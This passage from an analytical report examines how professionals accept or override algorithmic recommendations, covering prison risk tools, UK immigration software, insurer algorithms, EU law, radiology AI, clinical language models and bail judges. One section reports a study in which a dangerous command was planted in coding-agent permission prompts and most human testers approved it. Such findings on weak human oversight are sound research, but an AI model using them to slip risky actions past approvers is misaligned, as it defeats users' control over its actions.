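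Still, the evidence that officials accept a tool because it works is stronger in Catalonia than in Poland. According to Eticas' *e-Riscanvi*, the authorities ran a 16-month test with 675 prisoners and a control group of 225, and reported that predictions were 67% reliable with clinical judgment alone and 75% reliable with the algorithm's help. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, says it is about as accurate as human experts and that prison officials think well of it.

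This could justify taking RisCanvi seriously, but it doesn't fully justify accepting nearly every result, because a quarter of predictions were wrong even with the algorithm's help. Staff who almost never disagree with the tool will miss most of these errors, unless the errors occur mainly when they overrule it. They may, however, have no information that would show which predictions are wrong. Castillo Ocaranza also finds that the tool tends to be more lenient than the experts. If so, staff judging alone would have disagreed with some of its ratings, and near-total agreement would mean that RisCanvi is changing their decisions.

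Eticas cites a study of 410 prisoners who got temporary release in 2010, in which 42.7% of those whom RisCanvi rated as medium or high risk for violence did not reoffend. Many medium-risk prisoners should be expected not to reoffend, so this figure would show that the tool is weak only if low-risk prisoners had reoffended almost as often as those rated medium or high risk.

RisCanvi has changed since then. In 2016, it began to distinguish between types of reoffending, Euronews (2024) reports. An audit of 2015 to 2020 data by the firm Dribia found no serious discriminatory bias by age, gender or nationality, but the tool had failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. The Catalan government planned another update for 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Of the 7,302 prisoners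 involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 79% had no valid assessment at the time, so staff had no current rating to accept. Either staff had not yet done an assessment or it had passed its six-month limit.

### Who has to explain

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend what immigration officials should do next. Depending on the team, it might suggest preparing someone for removal from the country, moving them to digital reporting, or sharing their details with another government body. The software applies fixed rules to the department's records. A caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and can sometimes put it on hold.

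The campaign group Privacy International obtained partly redacted training materials through freedom-of-information requests. Its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describe several ways in which accepting a recommendation is easier than rejecting one. Caseworkers must give a reason when they reject a recommendation, usually from a menu, but not when they accept one. For some types of case, they have 20 days to change a rejection to an acceptance but only five to change an acceptance to a rejection. One team's managers must tell the staff who maintain the rules if caseworkers reject "too many" cases, but the guidance doesn't appear to define the number.

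Privacy International alleges that these features push officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The Home Office disputes this in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom-of-information ruling by the UK's data-protection regulator. The department says it has no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations. Accepting a recommendation also doesn't trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in another system. The regulator accepted this account and agreed that IPIC involves no automated decisions or profiling. But it was deciding whether the department could withhold documents, not whether the tool complied with data-protection law. Privacy International says the Home Office's own impact assessment acknowledges profiling.

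Requiring reasons only for rejections may have an innocent explanation. The training materials say that the reasons help to identify problems in the rules or the data, and a notice about "too many" rejections could serve the same purpose. But staff don't have to explain acceptances, so the department learns nothing about the bad recommendations they let through.

The effect on a hurried caseworker could still be large. Suppose a rejection takes one minute longer than an acceptance, and 40 of the day's 200 recommendations are wrong. A careful caseworker who rejected those 40 would need 40 more minutes than a colleague who accepted everything, finished on time and had nothing to explain.

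But having to give reasons only for rejections can't fully explain high acceptance. Doctors often have to choose a reason to override a drug alert, and they still override most alerts. They have their own plan to return to, whereas an IPIC caseworker starts with the software's suggestion and has to find a reason in the records to reject it. The Home Office doesn't appear to have published an acceptance rate for IPIC, so the evidence is about the system's design. It could probably calculate a rate, because its managers can already generate reports on activity in the system.

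The instructions for caseworkers vary by team. The digital reporting instructions tell them little more than to check the person's details and accept the recommendation if it is appropriate. The team that shares data with other agencies has to check the case against other databases, and managers review samples of both accepted and rejected cases. Reviewing accepted cases could catch wrong acceptances, which a rule requiring reasons only for rejections would miss.

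A related Home Office tool helped caseworkers with quarterly reviews of people who had to wear a GPS ankle tag as a condition of immigration bail. The caseworker entered details such as health problems and missed appointments, and the tool recommended either keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker. According to Privacy International, it couldn't recommend ending the tracking, so a caseworker who accepted every recommendation would never have released anyone from it. The Home Office says it stopped using this tool in August 2023, but Privacy International disputes that.

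### Targets and bulk denials at American insurers

American health insurers have been accused of going further and measuring staff by how closely they followed an algorithm. In November 2023, the health-news outlet STAT reported on naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that managed rehabilitation care for older patients. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home. According to STAT, managers told employees to keep stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the company applied the target to an employee's average, stays that ran longer than predicted would have to be offset by shorter ones.

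A target like this makes the acceptance rate almost useless as evidence of agreement. The rate would be high if the predictions were excellent, but also if employees thought the predictions were wrong and feared for their jobs. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

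The lawsuit's best-known allegation is that the software has a 90% error rate, because patients won about nine in ten appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, successful appeals reversed fewer than two in every 1,000 denials. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the appeals can't show how often the other denials were wrong. But they do suggest that employees or reviewers had accepted some recommendations that were rejected on closer review.

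The news organization ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the insurer Cigna used software to pick out claims where the treatment didn't match a list of approved diagnoses, and that doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna responded that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and that the reviews take place after patients have received treatment. Reviewing claims after treatment may reduce the harm to patients' health, but 1.2 seconds isn't enough time to read a medical file. The time per decision is much better evidence of the quality of review here than the acceptance rate.

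### When human involvement counts in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant, with exceptions such as explicit consent. To keep organizations from avoiding this rule by having someone simply approve automated decisions, the EU's data-protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that require meaningful human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it doesn't count.

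The Court of Justice of the EU extended this protection in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had rejected a loan application after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left unprotected, since the agency would deny making any decision and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

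The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. This is evidence of acceptance, whereas "draws strongly" seems to describe influence. Even without the score, a lender might have refused most of the same applicants based on their income and debts. A court will rarely have a trial like the one in Dane County to separate acceptance from influence, so it has to consider what the employees could see, how long they had, and whether they were free to disagree. By these standards, the Polish caseworkers' 96% would be suspicious but not conclusive, and 1.2 seconds per claim would be much harder to defend.

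The GDPR doesn't cover every tool described here. A separate EU directive governs data that police and prisons use to prevent crime, and it has a similar rule on automated decisions. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the absence of "meaningful human involvement" part of the legal definition of a solely automated decision.

Current guidance increasingly covers the conditions for oversight, such as training and time. The data-protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions published a paper on human oversight as automated decisions spread through health care, finance and public administration (EDPS, 2025). Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws still contain too little about the quality of oversight and about how the people responsible for it fit into an organization's governance.

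The EU's AI Act is more specific than the GDPR about what those people need. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Castillo Ocaranza notes that the Act classes the Catalan prison tool as high-risk. The tool might not have to comply until August 2, 2030, the deadline that the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities for high-risk systems already in use.

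## How do professionals respond to AI diagnoses and AI agents?

Clinicians override most drug alerts, while job-center staff accepted nearly every computer profile. Acceptance of newer AI tools also varies widely. Radiologists in one American hospital system agreed with an AI tool on 84% of the blood clots it flagged. Users of a coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission, but clinicians in Kenya fully followed only about 20% of a language model's most serious warnings. Most of these tools do more than add up points from a short list of facts, so checking their output takes expertise or time.

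### An AI check on lung scans

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. To find one, a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for dark gaps in blood vessels that should look white. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a large academic hospital system that gave its radiologists an AI tool to examine the same images. Eight sites adopted the tool between August 2019 and July 2022. The study covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, nearly half of which predate the tool. The comparison between radiologists and the AI uses 53,880 scans and 169 radiologists.

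The tool gives a yes-or-no answer. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list, shows an orange alert, and highlights the suspicious area on a key image. If it doesn't, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The researchers counted an acceptance if the diagnosis in the radiologist's signed report matched the AI's answer. A typical radiologist opened 99.7% of scans before the alert arrived, so the tool mostly served as a second opinion.

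Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. These are averages across radiologists, and the figures for all scans together are similar:

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI detected a clot | 8.9% of scans | 1.7% |
| AI detected no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists rejected almost as many negative findings as positive ones, roughly 850 against 940, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that they accept negative findings more readily. The acceptance percentages differ so much because the AI detected a clot in only about one scan in nine. A radiologist who diagnosed clots at the same rate, but independently of the AI's findings, would still have agreed with about 90% of the negative findings and only 10% of the positive ones. Compared with those figures, the radiologists' 84% agreement with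 positive findings is more impressive than their agreement with negative ones.

The study doesn't show how much of this agreement the AI caused. The researchers had no AI findings for scans from before the rollout, so they couldn't measure baseline agreement. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the rollout and 10.3% afterwards. As with the unchanged bail rate in Dane County, the AI could have added some diagnoses and removed a similar number.

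### Why radiologists rejected fewer findings over time

Radiologists rejected about 30% of positive AI findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly leveled off. They rejected 2–3% of negative findings throughout.

One explanation is that radiologists learned which of the flagged patients really had clots and decided that the tool deserved more trust. Another is automation bias, meaning that they gradually stopped questioning the tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also mention fear of liability for rejecting a finding that turns out to be a real clot.

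The acceptance rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans a year, of which 88 show a real clot and 12 don't:

| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Second year, after learning | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Second year, with automation bias | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Radiologists' rejection rate for AI diagnoses falls from 30% to 12% whether they are learning or developing automation bias. If they are learning, they still catch every false alarm and no longer dismiss real clots. If they are developing automation bias, the share of false alarms they catch falls from 100% to 33%, and eight patients a year are wrongly diagnosed with a clot.

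Specialists could investigate which happened by rereading a random sample of flagged scans from both years without seeing the AI's answer or the original report. This would show whether radiologists had become worse at rejecting false alarms. Separating automation bias from fear of liability would require more evidence, because both lead radiologists to accept false alarms. Interviews might help, as might comparing hospitals with different rules on recording disagreements with the AI. The timing of each radiologist's change would also help distinguish learning from automation bias, because learning should follow feedback about patients, while automation bias could grow without it.

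Some of the fall in rejection rates may not come from the radiologists. If they had started to confirm 18 more of every 100 flagged scans and nothing else had changed, the share of all scans with a diagnosed clot would have risen by nearly 2 percentage points, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change. The AI may have raised fewer false alarms as the mix of patients changed, or a change in patients may have hidden a real increase in diagnoses. The yearly rejection rates are also simple averages across sites that adopted the tool at different times, and the developer improved the interface during that period.

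Workload could also have encouraged deference. The average radiologist read 5.3 of these scans a month before the rollout and 10.4 after it, while the time from order to diagnosis stayed around 3.6 hours. But even ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's job, and rejection rates did not differ significantly between day, evening and night shifts.

Patient outcomes also don't show whether the growing agreement was good. The study describes mortality as roughly unchanged, and deaths within a year were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.8%. But deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, which is more than chance would easily explain. The share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56% to 75%, so the later patients may have been sicker to begin with.

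### Differences between radiologists

Individual radiologists' rejection rates varied widely around the average. In the first year, the 5% who disagreed most with the AI rejected at least about 65% of its positive findings. That threshold fell to 30% by the second year and rose to about 50% by the fifth. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from around 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then returned to more independent judgment.

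Small samples probably exaggerate this spread. Half of the 169 radiologists read only 1,920 scans between them, which would include about 200 positive findings, or two or three each. A radiologist who saw two positive findings would have a rejection rate of 50% after rejecting one and zero after accepting both, so these rates are weak evidence of a radiologist's attitude to the tool.

Women rejected 11.6% of positive findings and men rejected 18.0%. This gap is barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested several characteristics, so it could be due to chance. Experience made no clear difference.

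The study also measured engagement, meaning how often a radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's highlighted image before signing the report. Radiologists with moderate engagement agreed with the AI most:

| Radiologists, by engagement | Positive findings they hovered over | Positive findings they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8% | 19% |
| Second quarter | 18% | 12% |
| Third quarter | 26% | 9% |
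| Highest quarter | 45% | 19% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypass the tool and rely on their own reading, while the most engaged inspect its evidence closely and find reasons to reject it. This is plausible, but disagreement may also lead to close inspection, because a radiologist who sees no clot has a good reason to check what the AI flagged.

Hovering is also a crude measure of attention. The software recorded every hover as lasting one minute, so a glance looks the same as a careful inspection. A radiologist can examine the whole scan without hovering over the AI's image, so low engagement here is quite different from approving a request unread. The third quarter's high agreement doesn't mean its diagnoses were the most accurate.

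### Follow-up scans

Of the patients whose first scan the AI had analyzed, 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't detected, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the second scan in 54% of cases, and they disagreed in the same way again in 31%. When the radiologist had rejected a positive AI finding, both found no clot on the second scan in 65% of cases and both found one in 31%.

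Patients diagnosed with a clot usually get blood thinners, so a real clot may have disappeared by the second scan, and the 54% shouldn't be read as the radiologists' error rate. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of cases. Similarly, the clots that appeared after a rejected AI finding could be new ones or ones the radiologist had missed.

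The groups are also small. One had 48 patients whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot without the AI's support, and the other had 26 whose radiologist had rejected the AI's finding, so the 31% in the second group is eight people. Doctors presumably ordered repeat scans for patients who worried them, so even a larger group wouldn't represent all disagreements.

### Permission prompts and plans in a coding agent

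Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before many of these actions. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither post explains how Anthropic measured approval, so it is unclear whether the rate rose.

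The 97% approval rate leaves out permission that users gave in advance. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used a mode that skips the prompts or had turned off prompts for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. If users mostly turned off prompts for routine commands, the remaining prompts probably deserved more scrutiny than average, but users approved nearly all of them.

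The same company's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting work. General trust in the AI therefore does not explain the 97% well, since the same product produced both the plans and the commands. Users may read a plan carefully because it arrives at a natural stopping point and determines everything that follows, whereas a prompt to approve a command interrupts work already under way. Someone who has approved a plan also has good reason to approve the commands that carry it out.

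However, a user who rejects a plan may like most of it and want only one step changed. Anthropic's figures don't show how many rejected plans users abandoned and how many they approved after an edit.

Plans also give users more to object to. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, and the user has an independent 97% chance of being satisfied with each. The user will be satisfied with the whole plan only 61% of the time (0.97^16) and will reject it the other 39%. Real plans vary in length and their steps are related, so these figures are only illustrative. But users could reject plans far more often than commands even if they applied the same standard to both.

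### Testers who approved a dangerous command

To measure how often people reject dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring, and approving the prompt did no damage.

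Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the planted command. Some of them must have been reading the prompts, because ordinary users reject 3% of prompts, and rejecting at random at that rate would catch the command only 3% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is not far above 3%.

The fall looks like the desensitization that researchers suspect in clinicians who see too many alerts. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

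The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't destroy anything of theirs, so they would probably be more careful with their own projects. But a dangerous command in real work may be harder to spot than one chosen to be obvious, and regular users have had more time to get into the habit of approving. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people sometimes approve obviously dangerous commands, but only a rough guide to how often programmers do so at work.

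Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures while announcing that, from August 14, 2026, an automated check would replace most of the prompts by default on several of its plans. Low human detection rates helped justify that change, and the company chose which figures to release. Independent researchers with access to the logs could check, for example, whether experienced users reject dangerous commands more often than new users do.

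### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a chain of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses a language model to comment on the clinical officer's notes.

The first version of the tool, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that they used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, and that monthly use rose from 4% to 47%. An acceptance rate for such a tool would cover only visits in which clinicians asked for advice, and they might have been more willing to follow advice they had requested.

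Even so, clinicians often didn't act on the model's advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The reviewers judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians therefore kept out the other 48, a detection rate of about 42%. This rate may slightly understate how well they detected harmful advice, because some could have planned the same treatment before they saw the model's recommendation.

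An earlier check by Penda's own quality team found no harmful advice in 100 cases. At the 7.8% rate the outside reviewers found, it should have found about eight. The two groups probably had different standards for what counts as harmful, and a detection rate depends on that standard.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit automatically. When the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model reviews it and returns a color. Green means no concerns, and yellow puts an optional message behind a bell icon. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the notes unchanged.

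*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's introduction at 15 clinics, covering almost 40,000 visits from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the others, the model ran silently and logged the colors it would have shown, which provided the baseline that the radiology study lacked.

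At first, the warnings had little effect. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with at least one section still red, whether or not the clinician could see the colors. Penda then coached clinicians, showed them how their results compared with their colleagues', and made the software faster. The share of visits that ended with a red section fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for those without it. Because Penda made these changes together, the study can't show which of them worked.

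Some of the improvement came before any warning appeared. The share of visits that started with a red result fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or learned what to write to avoid a red result. They had a reason to do both, because Penda was tracking each clinician's red rate.

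Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it. This suggests that care improved, not just the tool's color ratings, but the reviewers saw only the notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

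A randomized trial of the same system began four days after that study ended and ran until July 16, 2025, without extra incentives to follow the advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, had a panel of family doctors review 1,000 of the model's red warnings. The panel rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It also judged whether clinicians had been justified in following or not following it:

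| Clinician's response to red warning | Cases | Panel considered it justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The acceptance rate is 19.5% if only full compliance counts and 76.8% if partial compliance counts too. The first figure resembles the response to drug-interaction alerts, and the second is closer to the radiologists' response to positive findings. Most of the decisions that the panel considered unjustified were cases of partial compliance. A log that records each warning as either accepted or overridden would misrepresent these cases.

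The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. Its members knew what the model had advised, which could have made the advice seem obvious. They also relied on written records, while the clinician saw the patient in person and might have known that a test was unaffordable or that a symptom had a harmless cause. Across the trial's more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

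### Choosing between good and bad advice in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether health workers can pick out a language model's better suggestions. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. For each of 660 patients, the health worker wrote a care plan, received the model's comments, and then wrote a revised plan. A doctor separately examined and treated each patient, so the health workers' plans did not affect care.

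The health workers made their first plan before they saw the advice, so the researchers could see what each person changed afterwards. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Although the health workers followed only about a third of these, they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and the tests they ordered for 33%.

The health workers were barely better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as toward it. So a moderate acceptance rate can come from people who are selective but can barely tell good advice from bad. The doctor's plan isn't a perfect standard, but the doctor had much more training and had seen the same patient.

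The doctors at the clinics found errors in 64% of the original plans and in nearly as many of the revised ones. Academic doctors who read the records of 59 of these patients, without meeting them, rated the revised plans significantly better. The academic doctors may have understood long-term risks better, especially those from high blood pressure, or they may have missed things that were clear only in person. This disagreement is a reason for caution about the fall in errors in Kenya, because reviewers there also relied on notes.

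The health workers reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and made an error in only 0.5%. But they had to write an explanation whenever they reported an error. In a final survey, 10 of the 18 who answered said the model's advice had contained errors at some point.

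## When professionals override a recommendation, are they right?

Experts who review doctors' overrides of drug alerts usually find most of them justified. Yet in one large American city, about 90% of judges did worse when they overrode a bail algorithm than if they had let it choose whom to release. Doctors may be overriding worse advice, since so many drug alerts are irrelevant. But researchers also judge the two kinds of override differently. Reviewers of drug alerts mostly ask whether the doctor had an acceptable reason, while the bail study measured what the defendants went on to do.

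### Outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a tool recommends release, but the judge sets bail that the defendant can't pay. The defendant stays in jail until trial, so nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. This makes harsh overrides hard to check. Lenient overrides are easier to check because the court sees whether the released defendant returns. But judges presumably release the high-risk defendants who seem safest to them, so those results don't show how the high-risk defendants kept in jail would have behaved.

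The same problem arises wherever one decision rules out the alternative. An employer doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have worked, and a doctor who keeps a drug order doesn't see how the patient would have done on another drug. Even later tests may not show whether the decision was right, as with the radiologists' follow-up lung scans.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption used. It is 98% if every detained defendant would have behaved well, and 0% if every one would have missed court or been rearrested.

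### Comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate

The judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity. The tool recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for new criminal activity, about 16% of cases. Judges generally based their decisions on this report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The city temporarily stopped using the tool in March 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews it relied on.

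Judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The tool still influenced them, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

Misconduct here means missing court or being rearrested before trial. Judges can't be ranked simply by the misconduct rate of the people they release. A judge who releases only the safest half of defendants will have a lower rate than one who releases nearly everyone, even if both are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 84% of defendants, the comparison works like this:

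1. Measure the misconduct rate among the people the judge released. Suppose it is 17%.
2. Rank all defendants by risk score, and find the cutoff at which the algorithm would also release 84%.
3. Estimate what the misconduct rate would be if judges released everyone below that cutoff. In this city, it was 13.8%.
4. Subtract the algorithm's rate from the judge's. This judge is 3.2 points worse than the algorithm.

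A judge who is stricter than the tool's designers but ranks defendants in the same order as the tool would get a difference of zero. The method therefore separates a judge's skill at predicting misconduct from the judge's choice of threshold. The choice of threshold accounted for most of the disagreement in New York.

Step 3 handles the missing outcomes by relying on the near-random assignment of cases. Judges worked in rotation, so those on the same kind of shift saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given cutoff, so the misconduct rate among those they released is close to what it would be if everyone below the cutoff were released. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate for defendants below the cutoff against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a straight line through the points, and read off the misconduct rate at a release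 rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of cutoffs and adjusted the final results for chance, which can make a judge with few cases look good or bad.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same number of people. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Angelova and colleagues report the 90% and 10% figures again in the 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, and say that most judges' override decisions were no better than random. The 2.4-point and 69% figures come from the 2023 working paper.

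The 90% estimate looks fairly solid. It has a standard error of 6 points, and it was 91% when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst behavior from the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The comparison with random release is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone. The rate among the 83% who were released was 15.9%. Together, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among the detained, so judges would have been jailing safer people than they released. That is possible, but an error of one point in the 14.7% estimate would move the 9% by about six points. A more flexible line gives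 an estimate of 13.5%, which would imply a barely believable 2% among the detained.

Judges who released more people did not have higher misconduct rates, which resembles RAND's finding on recidivism.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. The two groups of judges also had similar politics and years of experience. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so this result could be chance. Some judges in the better group may not have beaten the algorithm, because the group included any judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

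The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts that went into the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, so the other things they considered apparently helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that those other things mostly added noise.

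For example, the weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and ability to pay, while the weaker ones gave more weight to race.

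The weaker judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. The better judges more often ordered supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, the better judges' results may come from managing risk well as well as predicting it.

Vivid but irrelevant events affected the weaker judges more. Judges sometimes heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.6 points lower, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, which issued the working paper, shows that the weaker judges' largest drop was about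 12 points.

Across all judges, release rates after such a case fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The extra detentions were concentrated among people the tool rated low-risk, and misconduct among those released didn't noticeably fall. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, so the judges probably hadn't learned anything lasting about risk.

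Judges' performance was fairly consistent over time. After adjustment for noise, their results in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with results in the second half. A court could therefore try to give more discretion to judges with good records, but it would struggle to identify them because most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise, even with more than three years of data.

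### Hiring against a test

Employers have one advantage over courts because they sometimes hire an applicant they had earlier passed over. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) used this to study managers at 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers could see the rating but were free to ignore it.

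For each person a manager hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who wasn't hired, so hiring one yellow applicant ahead of ten green ones counted as ten exceptions. They divided the total by the largest number possible, given the applicants and vacancies, and got an average exception rate of 22%. This rate isn't the share of hires made against the test, so it can't be compared directly with the judges' 18%.

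After firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This mattered because half of workers left within about 99 days and the firms paid for several weeks of training. But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6–7% shorter stay, or about a week for a typical worker.

Data on applicants whom managers passed over and later hired support the same conclusion. Those rated yellow or green stayed 12–14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over green applicants stayed only 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired first, a difference that could be due to chance. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. In their output data, which covered about a quarter of the workers, exceptions did not appear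 to raise output per hour.

The main weakness is that the researchers couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have made an exception. The result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this mistake is less likely. It may not hold for more complex jobs, in which an interview could reveal more. These managers also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had less chance to learn from their mistakes.

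### How experts judge a doctor's override

Medical researchers more often ask experts to read the records and judge whether each override was appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* used this method on 496 primary care overrides from 2009 to 2011, at practices linked to two Boston hospitals. The overrides came from the 62 clinicians who overrode the largest share of alerts, so the results may not apply to their colleagues.

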